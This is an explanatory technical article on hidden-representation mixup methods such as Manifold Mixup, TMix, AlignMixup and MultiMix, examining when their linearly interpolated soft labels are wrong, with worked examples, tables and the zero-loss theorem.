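# Soft labels for mixed hidden representations, and when they are wrong

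## What does it mean to mix two examples inside a network?

Hidden mixing is a technique for training neural networks that sort inputs, such as images or sentences, into classes. It runs two training examples separately through part of the network, takes a weighted average of the intermediate results, and trains the network to give that average a label blended in the same proportion. A blend of three parts cat to one part dog gets the label 75% cat, 25% dog. The technique grew out of a simpler one from 2017 that averages the raw inputs. Both often make classifiers more accurate, but neither guarantees that the blended label is correct. A point three quarters of the way from a dog to a cat might be 75% cat, clearly a cat, a fox, or something that belongs to no class.

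### Classifiers, layers and labels

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and outputs a probability for each class. A neural network computes those probabilities in layers. The first layer turns the pixel values into a new vector of numbers, the next layer turns that vector into another one, and so on to the output. The vector a layer computes from an input is the input's hidden representation at that layer.

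The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) splits a classifier into a feature mapping, which turns the input into a vector z, and a classification head, which computes softmax(Wz + b). Here W is a matrix and b is a vector, and Wz + b gives one score per class. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts W, b and the parameters of the feature mapping together.

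Each training example carries a label. A hard label puts all its weight on one class, and a soft label spreads the weight over several. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) contrast the hard label [1, 0, 0] with the soft label [0.8, 0.1, 0.1]. Soft labels are older than mixing and have more than one source. If several people label the same face and disagree about its expression, their votes form a soft label that carries information about the picture. Label smoothing takes a fixed share of the weight, typically 0.1, and spreads it evenly over all the classes. This is meant to keep the predicted probabilities from reaching 0 and 1, not to measure anything about the example.

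They run there because of the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The usual choice is cross-entropy. For a label y and a prediction p over K classes it is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log p_k$$

With a hard label, only the correct class contributes to the loss. The loss is −log p (using the natural logarithm, as throughout), where p is the predicted probability of that class. It reaches zero only at p = 1, so ordinary training always rewards more certainty on the training examples. Valdenegro-Toro lists this as one reason classifiers become overconfident.

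### Input mixup, the starting point

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training on averages of pairs instead. Draw two training examples at random, with inputs x₁ and x₂ and hard labels y₁ and y₂, pick a mixing ratio λ between 0 and 1, and train on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2.$$

Input mixup takes a few lines of code. The program shuffles a batch of examples and mixes the batch with its shuffled copy. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a nearly identical method from about the same time, Between-Class learning, which differs in how it draws the mixing ratio.

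Zhang and colleagues tested how much of mixup's benefit comes from the label, using CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each variant with two strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), and the figures below are the better of the two. Ordinary training had a test error of 5.18%. Mixing the images but keeping the hard label of whichever image weighed more gave almost the same error, 5.17%. Mixing the images and smoothing the labels by a fixed amount lowered it to 4.98%, and full input mixup, where the label follows λ, lowered it to 4.24%. This is one network on one small benchmark, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from the interpolated label, so it matters more if that label is often wrong.

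The mixing ratio comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which lives on the interval from 0 to 1, is symmetric around one half, and has a density proportional to λ^(α−1)(1−λ)^(α−1). The single number α decides how thorough the mixing is:

- At α = 0.2, about two thirds of the draws land within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, so most mixes are one real example with a faint trace of another.
- At α = 1 the distribution is uniform, and a fifth of the draws land that close to an end.
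- At α = 2 only about 6% do, while some 30% fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

As α approaches zero, the method approaches ordinary training, and as α grows, every mix approaches half and half. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a harder problem with 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, they found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 helped. These values keep most mixes close to one of the two examples. Large values led to underfitting, meaning that the network no longer fitted even the real training data well.

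Zhang and colleagues describe it as prior knowledge that a linear blend of inputs should have a linear blend of targets, but this is an assumption. They defend it on the grounds that linear behaviour between examples is about the simplest behaviour available, and that it reduces erratic predictions away from the training data.

### Moving the mix inside

Hidden mixing applies the same two formulas to hidden representations. *Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) picks a layer at random for each batch and mixes there. If only the input layer can be chosen, the method is identical to input mixup.

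The average of two photographs is a double exposure, which looks unlike a normal photograph of either subject. Verma and colleagues argue that averaging works better in deeper layers, because the representations there tend to vary in fewer directions and already suit a linear classifier, so the points in between should be more meaningful. Zhang and colleagues had tried mixing at five depths in 2017, with one fixed depth per network, but no depth matched their best result with raw inputs. Methods for text have to average vectors that stand for words or sentences, because nobody can take 75% of one word and 25% of another.

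A small example shows what the mixed label does. Suppose a layer computes just two numbers, and that a photograph of a cat produces (2, 0) and a photograph of a dog (0, 4). With λ = 0.75 the mixed representation is

$$0.75\,(2, 0) + 0.25\,(0, 4) = (1.5,\ 1.0),$$

and its interpolated label is (0.75, 0.25). The remaining layers carry on from (1.5, 1.0) as if it had come from a real photograph, and output a prediction. Here is what three possible predictions cost, first under the interpolated label and then under the hard label "cat":

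| Prediction (cat, dog) | Cost under (0.75, 0.25) | Cost under (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.562 | 0.288 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.655 | 0.105 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1.159 | 0.010 |

The two columns rank the predictions in opposite orders. Under the interpolated label, loss is lowest when the prediction matches the label. It rises as the network becomes more confident in cat, and grows without limit as the predicted probability of dog goes to zero. If the point (1.5, 1.0) belongs to the cats, training on this label pushes the network away from the right answer.

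Even the best prediction has a loss of 0.562, because no prediction can reach zero loss against a soft label. In *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) calculate the average minimum loss for input mixup with α = 1 and C equally common classes as (C − 1)/(2C), or 0.45 for ten classes. Averaged over λ, the minimum loss is 1/2 for a pair from different classes and zero for a pair from the same class, and a fraction (C − 1)/C of the pairs come from different classes. This minimum depends only on the labels, so it also applies to hidden mixing. A training loss that stalls near 0.45 is therefore no sign of trouble, and nobody can tell from the loss alone whether the labels were right.

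### What the true label could be

"If the point truly belongs to the cats" hides a difficulty. What would make that true?

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, start from the fact that most possible inputs are not examples of anything. They call the set of valid examples the data manifold, assume that each valid example has exactly one label, and stress that the labelling function "is not defined" outside the manifold. For images, the manifold is a tiny part of pixel space, and *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes most points in that space as meaningless noise. The manifold may also be disconnected. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites 2023 work by Brown and colleagues in which images of the same class seemed to share one region, while different classes occupied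 disconnected regions. If that is right, a straight line from a cat to a dog in pixel space has to cross a gap. In a hidden layer, the counterpart of the manifold is the set of vectors that the layer computes from valid inputs, and the average of two vectors in this set may not be in the set.

Sometimes, though, the mixed point coincides with a real example, and then its true label is that example's label. Guo and colleagues call this collision manifold intrusion and show a handwritten 1 averaged with a handwritten 5. The result looks like an 8 and closely resembles real 8s in the data set, but input mixup labels it half 1 and half 5. In hidden mixing, the equivalent is a real input whose representation at that layer equals the mixed vector. Whether a collision happens with raw pixels depends only on the data and the mixing ratio, but inside a network it also depends on the parameters, which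 change during training.

Liu and colleagues use a more statistical notion, also for input mixing. They take the true label to be the real class probabilities at the mixed point, P(Y | X), and compare these with the average of the probabilities at the two ends. The two agree for every pair and every ratio only if the class probabilities change linearly across the whole input space. Real class probabilities presumably don't, since a photograph of a cat can be altered a good deal and still show a cat, then stop showing one fairly quickly. This definition allows for degrees of error, whereas a collision is all or nothing. But it needs P(Y | X) to exist at the mixed point, and data determine that only where inputs occur, so someone has to assume a value off the manifold. Guo and Mao also co-wrote the 2023 paper, so the same researchers have worked both with a label that does not exist off the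 manifold and with one that exists everywhere.

The remaining option is to ask someone to label the mixture. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) showed people blends of two CIFAR-10 images, named the two classes, and asked them to estimate the ratio. Plotted against the true ratio, the typical estimates followed an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line, and one even blend of a bird and a cat was judged to be 99% bird. People can't read a hidden vector directly, so *inversedMixup* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decode the mixed vector into a sentence, which a person or another model can then label. An even mix of "What is the Milky Way?", a request for a description, and "What year was Mercury discovered?", a request for a number, decoded to "What is the name of this planet?", which is a request for neither.

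Labels of this kind are available even where no real example is nearby, which makes them the most practical of the three but also the easiest to overinterpret. People will give a ratio for a smear of pixels if asked for one. A language model tends to write a fluent sentence from any vector, so the label applies to the decoded sentence, and to the vector only as far as the decoding is faithful.

Many mixed points may have no colliding example, no well-defined class probability and no reliable decoding. The interpolated label is then neither true nor false, and can be judged only by whether training on it helps. Guo and colleagues treat it as a constraint on the model. Any function that classifies every valid example correctly is a perfect classifier, whatever it does elsewhere, and input mixup removes some of that freedom by requiring the function to be linear between examples.

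Training on mixed examples can still change a model's predictions on real inputs. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) works through a case with only two possible inputs, x = −1 and x = 1, where the positive class occurs a quarter and three quarters of the time, respectively. Ordinary training of a logistic model, which fits an S-shaped curve, reproduces both frequencies exactly. Input mixup adds targets along the straight line between them. At x = 0.5, the line is at 0.625 and the fitted curve is at 0.634, with no observations there to compare them with. Training on the mixed examples nevertheless flattens the curve a little, so the predictions at −1 and 1 no longer match the observed frequencies.

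## How do Manifold Mixup and its successors assign the label?

Manifold Mixup uses the same label rule as input mixup, so the mixed label depends only on λ and the two original labels, not on the content of the examples or the state of the network. Later methods have mostly changed what they average but kept the label rule, even in some cases where a single λ no longer describes the mix very well.

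### The five steps

Verma and colleagues split the network at a layer k. They write g_k for the part that turns an input into the hidden representation at layer k, and f_k for the part that turns this representation into a prediction, so the whole network is f(x) = f_k(g_k(x)). One training step goes as follows:

1. Pick a layer k at random from a list of eligible layers. The list may include layer 0, the input itself.
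2. Run two batches of examples through the network as far as layer k.
3. Draw λ from Beta(α, α), and average the two sets of representations and the two sets of labels with weights λ and 1 − λ.
4. Run the averaged representations through the remaining layers to get predictions.
5. Compute the loss against the averaged labels, and send the gradients back through the whole network, including the layers below k.

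As in input mixup, the second batch is a shuffled copy of the first, so the lower layers run only once. The whole batch shares one layer and one λ. Verma and colleagues considered drawing a separate layer and λ for each example, but this performed no better. If λ is 0.75, every pair from different classes gets a 75/25 label, while a pair from the same class keeps its hard label.

Over many batches, the procedure minimises

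$$L(f) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(x,y)\sim P}\ \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{(x',y')\sim P}\ \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\lambda\sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)}\ \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{k\sim S}\ \ell\big(f_k(\mathrm{Mix}_\lambda(g_k(x), g_k(x'))),\ \mathrm{Mix}_\lambda(y, y')\big),$$

where Mix_λ(a, b) = λa + (1 − λ)b and ℓ is the cross-entropy. Each E is an average over one random choice:

- The first two average over pairs of examples, drawn independently from the data distribution P. For n training examples, *Mixup Regularization* (2025) writes them as a sum over all n² ordered pairs, divided by n². In n of those pairs an example meets itself, and the loss is that of ordinary training.
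- The third averages over the mixing ratio. Verma and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 4. The best was 2 on three of their four image benchmarks and 0.2 on the fourth, Tiny ImageNet.
- The last averages over the set S of eligible layers. For most of their networks, S held the input and the outputs of the first two blocks of layers, with equal chances. One batch in three was therefore plain input mixup.

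The choice of layer k affects the prediction in the loss but not the label. A pair mixed with λ = 0.75 gets the label (0.75, 0.25) whether the network averages pixels or the outputs of the eighth layer. These two mixtures are very different, and if they have true labels at all, there is no obvious reason why the labels should agree.

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the loss also splits into two ordinary ones:

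$$\ell(p,\ \lambda y + (1-\lambda)y') = \lambda\,\ell(p, y) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(p, y').$$

Training on "75% cat, 25% dog" is the same as training on the mixed vector twice, once as a cat with weight 0.75 and once as a dog with weight 0.25. If the vector represents a cat, a quarter of the weight goes to the wrong hard label.

Step 5 is the main difference from input mixup. In input mixup the mixed point is fixed, and training can change only the prediction. In hidden mixing the gradient also reaches the layers that produced the two source vectors, so training can move the mixed point to fit its label better. Verma and colleagues tested how much this matters by blocking the gradient at the mixing layer. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network, this raised the error from 2.95% to 4.33%, compared with 3.82% for input mixup and 4.83% for ordinary training. Some of the increase may come from training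 the lower layers less, since they received updates only when the randomly chosen mixing layer was below them.

### Why should an average of hidden vectors mean anything?

One of the two reasons Verma and colleagues give for the label is the arithmetic of word vectors, in which king − man + woman lands near queen. This is evidence that directions in such a space can carry meaning, but it is weak support for the label. The sum contains a negative weight, so it isn't an average, and the result is a complete word rather than a blend. It therefore doesn't show that the midpoint between king and queen is half of each.

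Their other reason, that deep representations already suit a linear classifier, is closer to the point. If only a linear classifier remains above the mix, its scores do mix linearly, because

$$W(\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda)z_2) + b = \lambda(Wz_1 + b) + (1-\lambda)(Wz_2 + b).$$

Softmax is not linear, so interpolating the scores does not interpolate the probabilities. Suppose the cat score is 6 higher than the dog score for a real cat and 6 lower for a real dog. At λ = 0.75 the cat score is 3 higher, which softmax turns into 95% cat, while the interpolated label is 75% cat. To get 75%, the difference for the real examples would have to shrink from 6 to about 2.2, and then the real cat would get only 90%. A linear classifier that gives both real examples probabilities near 100% therefore can't also match the interpolated label between them. If more layers remain above the mix, they can change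 the scores nonlinearly to match it.

An idealised experiment in the same paper shows what a good space for mixing would look like. Verma and colleagues rendered images from known factors so that they could average the factors directly. In one task, the factor was an angle. Training images had label 0 between −70° and −50° and label 1 between 50° and 80°. The test used angles nearer the middle, with label 0 from −30° to −10° and label 1 from 10° to 30°. Mixing the angles gave 95% accuracy, although most of the interpolated labels were not strictly true. For example, a 75/25 mix of −60° and 65° gives an image at about −29° with the label 0.25, but that angle has the hard label 0 in the test.

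Verma and colleagues then changed the test but not the training data. In the new test, label 0 covered −30° to −20° and label 1 covered −10° to 30°. The midpoint between the two classes' average training angles is 2.5°, so a classifier that had learned the interpolated labels should misclassify everything from −10° to 2.5°. If the two classes are equally common, that is about 16% of the test set, and the measured accuracy was 84%. The close match is partly luck, since the first test also fell short of 100% with no such mismatch. But the result suggests that even in an ideal space, the linear label puts the boundary in the right place only if the true boundary lies near the midpoint. They present the experiment as an illustration and do not claim that trained networks find such a space.

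### Text: wordMixup, senMixup and TMix

The first adaptation to text came from Guo, Mao and Zhang (2019), in *Augmenting Data with Mixup for Sentence Classification*. A sentence enters a text classifier as a list of word vectors, one per word. Their wordMixup pads the shorter sentence with zeros and averages the lists position by position, the first word with the first and so on:

$$\tilde{B}_t = \lambda B_t + (1-\lambda)B'_t.$$

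wordMixup pairs words without regard to their roles in their sentences. Past the end of the shorter sentence, the mix is just the longer sentence's word vector scaled down. Jin and colleagues class wordMixup as input-level mixing, but it can equally count as hidden mixing at the earliest possible depth, because the table of word vectors is itself a layer and was trainable in several of the experiments.

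The companion method, senMixup, mixes hidden representations at the opposite end of the network. An encoder turns each sentence into one vector, and senMixup takes a weighted average of the two vectors just before the final softmax layer. Both methods draw the weight λ uniformly (α = 1) and use the linear label.

Guo and colleagues point out that a slight change to one word can dramatically alter a sentence's meaning. They use this to argue against older methods that swap words for synonyms and keep the label, though it might seem to count against a linear label as well. The same three researchers had described manifold intrusion a year earlier, but here they leave it to future work, along with the question of what the mixed sentences look like.

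TMix, the core of *MixText* (Chen, Yang and Yang, 2020), runs two texts through the lower layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model, averages their hidden states, and passes the result through the upper layers. Unlike Verma and colleagues, Chen and colleagues chose the eligible layers based on what they encode. Earlier research on BERT had found that layer 3 is best at surface properties such as sentence length, while layer 9 helps with semantic tests such as detecting whether two clauses have been swapped. For each batch, TMix draws its layer from 7, 9 and 12, which carry both grammatical and semantic information.

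One argument for mixing hidden vectors is that decoding their average can produce a sentence with a mixed meaning. But a sentence with a mixed meaning does not necessarily have a mixed label. When Kong and colleagues blended a question about the Milky Way with one about Mercury, the result plausibly combined both topics but belonged to neither question's class.

TMix mixes the labels linearly, with two small changes around the rule. After drawing λ, it replaces λ with the larger of λ and 1 − λ, so the first text always has at least half the weight. And the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

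$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde{y}\,\|\,p) = \sum_k \tilde{y}_k \log\frac{\tilde{y}_k}{p_k},$$

which equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the label. That entropy doesn't depend on the prediction, so for a given label both losses push the prediction in the same direction. Unlike cross-entropy, the KL divergence reaches zero when the prediction matches a soft label. Zero loss still means only that the network reproduces the label, not that the label is true.

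The full MixText system is for tasks with few labelled texts and many unlabelled ones, so some of the labels it mixes are guesses. It paraphrases each unlabelled text by translating it into German or Russian and back, and takes a weighted average of the current model's predictions for the original and the paraphrases. It then sharpens the result by raising each probability to the power 1/T, with T below 1, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, a guess of (0.6, 0.4) becomes about (0.69, 0.31). TMix then mixes both guessed and real labels. A mixed label can be wrong because the interpolation is wrong or because the guess was, and sharpening makes a wrong guess more confident. The first text has at least half the weight, so when it is labelled, at least half of the mixed label comes from a real one.

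According to *The Art of Mixology* (2026), text mixing usually averages whole-sentence representations just before the classifier, is still used mostly for classification, and has been little explored for fine-tuning models that generate text.

### Images: AlignMixup, MultiMix and Dense MultiMix

In an image network, a hidden representation is often a grid, with one vector for each region of the picture. Averaging two grids cell by cell can combine a dog's head with the sky above a penguin. Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues (2021), in *AlignMixup*, match the regions first. Their grids have 4 × 4 cells, hence r = 16 vectors per image, and the method compares every vector a_i of the first image with every vector a′_j of the second:

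$$m_{ij} = \lVert a_i - a'_j \rVert^2.$$

It then looks for the cheapest way to match the two sets, a problem known as optimal transport. The solution is an r × r table P of non-negative numbers, with every row and every column summing to 1/r, that minimises the total matching cost Σ P_ij m_ij minus ε times the entropy of P. A small ε gives nearly one-to-one matches, and a large one spreads each match over many cells. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm finds the table by computing exp(−m_ij/ε) for every pair and rescaling rows and columns in turn until the sums are right. Multiplying P by r turns each row into a set of weights that sum to 1. With these weights, AlignMixup builds a rearranged version Ã of the second image's grid, in which each cell holds the features that best match the same cell of the first image. The mix is

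$$\lambda A + (1-\lambda)\tilde{A}, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)y'.$$

Ã has the second image's features but the first image's layout, and the label gives no weight to the layout. Venkataramanan and colleagues decoded the mixes into pictures, which the classifier never saw, to see what they contained. With a penguin as the first image and a dog as the second, the mix at λ = 0 looked like a penguin's pose covered in a dog's texture. Its label is 100% dog, though many people would presumably give the penguin's outline some weight. AlignMixup also uses the reverse case, in which the second image supplies the layout. The printed formula for that case attaches the label weights to the wrong images, presumably because of a notation error.

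The same pictures are also evidence about Manifold Mixup. Without the matching step, the decoded mixes looked like two overlaid images, much like those from input mixup. As far as this decoder could show, averaging in a deep layer did not by itself produce an animal halfway between the two.

The same team dropped the matching two years later and changed the number of examples. Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples*, introduced MultiMix, which averages an entire batch of 128 images at once. It mixes just before the classifier, where one more mixed example costs almost nothing, and makes about 1,000 of them per batch. Each has its own list of 128 weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two weights that sum to 1. If the columns of Z are the batch's hidden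 vectors, those of Y its labels, and those of Λ the weight lists, then

$$\tilde{Z} = Z\Lambda, \qquad \tilde{Y} = Y\Lambda.$$

This is the linear rule, but it produces quite different labels. When the Dirichlet parameter is 1, the heaviest of the 128 images gets only about 4% of the weight on average. In a batch with ten equally common classes, each class gets about 10% of the label, give or take 3 percentage points. Almost every MultiMix label therefore spreads its weight widely across the classes, and almost every mixed vector lies near the batch average. It barely makes sense to ask whether such a label is true, since the vector is unlikely to match a real image of any class. MultiMix applies to only half the batches, and the rest get ordinary input mixup.

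Dense MultiMix goes back to the grid and mixes each cell separately, with its own weights. This requires a label for every cell, but the data have only one per image, so each cell inherits its image's label. A patch of grass in a photograph of a cat is therefore labeled "cat". To reduce the effect of such wrong labels, the method computes an attention score for every cell, for instance by comparing the cell's features with the image's average features. It multiplies the randomly drawn weights by these scores, rescales them to sum to 1, and uses the result to mix both features and labels.

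For example, a cat image and a dog image might each have a drawn weight of 0.5. If the attention in one cell is 0.3 for the cat and 0.1 for the dog, the products are 0.15 and 0.05, and rescaling them makes both the mix and the label 75% cat and 25% dog. The sum before rescaling, 0.2, becomes the cell's weight in the loss. If both images had an attention of only 0.02 there, the label would be an even split, but the cell would count a tenth as much. Both the label and its weight therefore depend on attention scores, which may be inaccurate.

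### Graphs

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as a molecule's atoms and bonds. Graphs are awkward to average because they can differ in size and their nodes have no natural order. *Mixup for Node and Graph Classification* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem when classifying whole graphs by first using a network to summarize each graph as a single vector. It then averages two of these vectors with weights λ and 1 − λ, where λ is drawn from Beta(α, α) and α is 1 by default, and averages the labels in the same way.

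Classifying single nodes is harder, because a node's representation depends on its neighbours. To mix nodes i and j, the method averages their input features using λ. It then runs every layer twice, once with i's neighbours and once with j's, and averages the two results with the same λ before the next layer. The neighbours' representations come from an earlier pass without mixing. Otherwise each neighbour's representation would already be mixed with that of a third node, which the label doesn't account for.

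Wang and colleagues tried the method without the earlier pass, a rare direct test of a label that leaves out part of the mix. On Pubmed, a network of medical papers, accuracy was 85.8% without the pass, 86.4% with ordinary training and 87.9% with the full method. On Yelp's network of users, the corresponding scores were 64.2, 65.3 and 66.3. The Pubmed loss relative to ordinary training is small compared with the spread between runs, but Yelp also showed a loss. The same linear label went from helping to slightly hurting performance once the features no longer matched it.

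*GraphMix* (2019) applies Manifold Mixup to an ordinary network that ignores the graph's edges, so the mixing doesn't involve a node's neighbours. This network shares its parameters with a graph network, which is trained normally.

*GDM* (Alchihabi and Guo, 2023) decodes the mix back into a graph. A separate network turns each graph's structure into node vectors, GDM averages the vectors of two graphs, and a decoder computes a strength for every possible edge. GDM drops the weak edges and, if the original graphs were unweighted, gives every remaining edge a strength of 1. The label is still linear in λ, so it changes smoothly, while each edge appears or disappears abruptly. Two mixes with slightly different λ can have the same edges but slightly different node features and labels.

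### Which methods depart from the linear rule?

In the table, "linear" means that the label uses exactly the weights that the program drew.

| Method | What it mixes | Where | Ratio | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold Mixup | Two examples | Random layer, sometimes the input | One λ per batch, Beta(α, α) | Linear |
| wordMixup | Two sentences, word by word | Word vectors | Uniform λ | Linear |
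| senMixup | Two sentence vectors | Just before softmax layer | Uniform λ | Linear |
| TMix | Two texts | BERT layer 7, 9 or 12 | Beta(α, α), then the larger of λ and 1 − λ | Linear; in MixText, some source labels are guesses |
| AlignMixup | Two images with matched regions | Last feature grid, or the input without matching | Beta(α, α) | Linear, though layout comes from one image |
| MultiMix | A whole batch | Just before the classifier | Dirichlet, new weights for each mix | Linear in all the weights |
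| Wang and colleagues | Two graphs, or two nodes | Graph vector; for nodes, the input and every layer | Beta(α, α) | Linear |
| GDM | Two graphs | Node features and structure vectors | Beta(α, β) | Linear |
| Dense MultiMix | A whole batch, cell by cell | Feature grid before the classifier | Dirichlet, rescaled by attention | Departs: follows the rescaled weights |
| Nonlinear Mixup | Two sentences, number by number | Word vectors | A separate λ for each number | Departs: learned from the mixed input |
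| inversedMixup | Two sentence vectors, then decoded | Output of the sentence encoder | Beta(α, α) | Departs: a language model relabels the sentence |

Nonlinear Mixup, which Jin and colleagues describe, draws a separate mixing ratio for each number in each word vector, so there is no single λ to copy into the label. Instead, the model learns to compute the label from the mixed input. The computed label could in principle reflect the content of the mix, but there is no true label to train it on.

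InversedMixup, by Kong and colleagues, mixes two sentence vectors, decodes the result into a new sentence, and has a language model label it. They first train a small adaptor that converts sentence vectors into a form the language model can read. The adaptor learns by reconstructing sentences from a large body of unlabelled text, then trains on the task's own data, in alternation with the classifier. Kong and colleagues began with the linear rule, which would label the new sentence λy + (1 − λ)y′, but dropped it because many decoded sentences did not fit that label. The classifier trains on the decoded sentence and never on the mixed vector.

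Recent applied work often keeps the original linear rule. *Data-Efficient Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for Unimproved Roads* (2025) has only 37 labelled scans of the target roads. It mixes the features of individual points within these scans and mixes their labels linearly. *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (2025) mixes one image's features with those of a second image, which are first shifted towards the conditions where the model will be used. It mixes the two class labels linearly, without adjusting for the shift.

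*CASP* (2026) uses hidden mixing for a different purpose. Its classifiers must learn new classes over time from a few examples each, so it mixes the vectors for small image patches to simulate classes that have not arrived yet. A mixture of cat and dog vectors may then represent a third animal, which is hard to reconcile with a label split between cat and dog. *CASP* lists as an open problem how to keep labels consistent with the content when a method mixes only some of the patches.

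## Can training make the interpolated labels consistent?

The best argument for hidden mixing is that training can rearrange the representations until they fit the linearly interpolated labels. Verma and colleagues make this argument, starting from a case where the same point gets two conflicting labels.

### One point, two labels

Suppose a layer computes two numbers, and the red and blue examples each form a loose cloud. The midpoint between a red example, A1, and a blue example, B2, gets the label 50% red, 50% blue. The line from another red example, A2, to another blue example, B1, may pass through the same point near B1, which would give it the label 5% red, 95% blue. The network can make only one prediction there. If both labels occur equally often, cross-entropy is lowest when the network predicts their average, 27.5% red. The loss is then about 0.14 higher, on average, than if each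 label had its own point.

Hard labels can also conflict. If two examples of class 1 are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two of class 2 are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), both same-class pairs have their midpoint at (0, 0). Interpolation therefore labels that point 100% class 1 from one pair and 100% class 2 from the other.

This four-point example comes from Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021). Their paper, *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training*, is about input mixup, where the examples can't move. They show that the ideal classifier predicts, at each point, the average label of all the mixes that land close by, which can make it misclassify its own training data. In one case, three examples lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, with 0 and 2 in class 1 and 1 in class 2. When α is very large, almost every mix is half and half, so mixing 0 with 2 gives roughly 1, labelled class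 1. These mixes are twice as common as mixes of 1 with itself, so the ideal classifier gives the middle example a two-thirds probability of class 1. A small network trained with α = 128 gave it 65%. With α = 1, the network gave it 16% and classified all three examples correctly.

A hidden layer can remove this conflict. If it computes |x − 1|, it maps both 0 and 2 to 1, and maps 1 to 0. Each class is then a single point, so every mix of the two points has only one possible label.

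Real image sets may not need such a rearrangement to fit the original examples. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that the ideal input mixup classifier labels every training example correctly if none lies on a line between an example of another class and any other example. They also trained an 18-layer network using mixup with α = 1024 on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and its accuracy on the original training data was within 1% of ordinary training. These results cover only the original examples, and the labels of the mixes can still conflict with one another.

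### The zero-loss theorem

Theorem 1 of Verma and colleagues gives a condition under which all the conflicts can disappear. Assume that the layers below and above the mixing layer can compute any function. If the mixing layer has at least d − 1 units, where d is the number of classes, the mixing loss on the training set can reach zero, and a linear map from the mixing layer to the labels achieves this.

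The proof constructs the solution. Put every training example of class i at the same point h_i, and look for a matrix A and a vector b with

$$A^\top h_i + b = y_i \quad \text{for every class } i.$$

If the points h_i are the columns of a matrix H, these equations become AᵀH + b1ᵀ = I, where 1 is a vector of ones and I is the identity matrix. I has rank d and b1ᵀ has rank one, so with a suitable b, AᵀH needs only rank d − 1. A layer with d − 1 units is wide enough for that. The output for any mix is then

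$$A^\top(\lambda h_i + (1-\lambda)h_j) + b = \lambda(A^\top h_i + b) + (1-\lambda)(A^\top h_j + b) = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

which is exactly the interpolated label.

The classes sit at the corners of a simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Each point in a simplex is a weighted average of the corners with exactly one set of weights, so it can have only one label.

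A linear output map requires dim(H) ≥ d − 1. A nonlinear map can work with fewer dimensions, because in three dimensions any number of class points can be placed so that none of the line segments between them cross. In two dimensions this is possible for up to four classes, but with five, some segments must cross or overlap.

The corollary concerns layers with more than d − 1 units. Such a layer has dim(H) − d + 1 directions that A ignores, so examples of the same class can differ along them without changing the output. With 12 units and 10 classes, nine directions distinguish the classes, and examples of the same class can vary along the other three. With nine units, each class has to collapse to a point. According to a blog post from Mila, the Montreal AI institute where several of the method's inventors worked, a direction that points from one class to another should have no variation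 within a class. Verma and colleagues call this loss of variation flattening.

The corollary requires very little flattening in a wide layer. With 1,024 units and ten classes, the representations of each class can still vary in 1,015 directions. Verma and colleagues write that in larger layers most directions will be empty within each class, but their formula implies that most directions remain free once the layer has more than 2(d − 1) units, where d is the number of classes. For ten classes, that threshold is 18 units.

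Reaching zero loss requires a loss function that is zero when the prediction equals the target, such as squared error or KL divergence. The minimum of cross-entropy is instead the entropy of the label. The theorem's linear map also outputs the label directly, without a softmax. The construction therefore doesn't carry over to cross-entropy when only a softmax classifier remains above the mix, as in senMixup.

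### Do trained networks flatten their representations?

To test for flattening, Verma and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST and computed the singular values of each class's representations. These are roughly the lengths of the axes of an ellipsoid fitted to the class, so a flat class has only a few large ones. The results for the first hidden layer were as follows, with the ratio added here:

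| Training | Largest singular value | Sum of the others | Ratio of sum to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.73 | 78.67 | 1.52 |
| Weight decay | 33.76 | 73.36 | 2.17 |
| Dropout (switching off random units) | 28.83 | 77.47 | 2.69 |
| Input mixup | 33.46 | 66.89 | 2.00 |
| Manifold Mixup | 31.65 | 40.98 | 1.29 |

Manifold Mixup lowered the sum of the smaller singular values by 48%, compared with 15% for input mixup. Verma and colleagues interpret this as flattening, but Manifold Mixup also lowered the largest singular value by 39%. Scaling down the whole layer would lower every singular value without flattening the representations. The ratio of the smaller values' sum to the largest value is unaffected by scale, and it fell only from 1.52 to 1.29, so much of the drop in this layer may be shrinkage.

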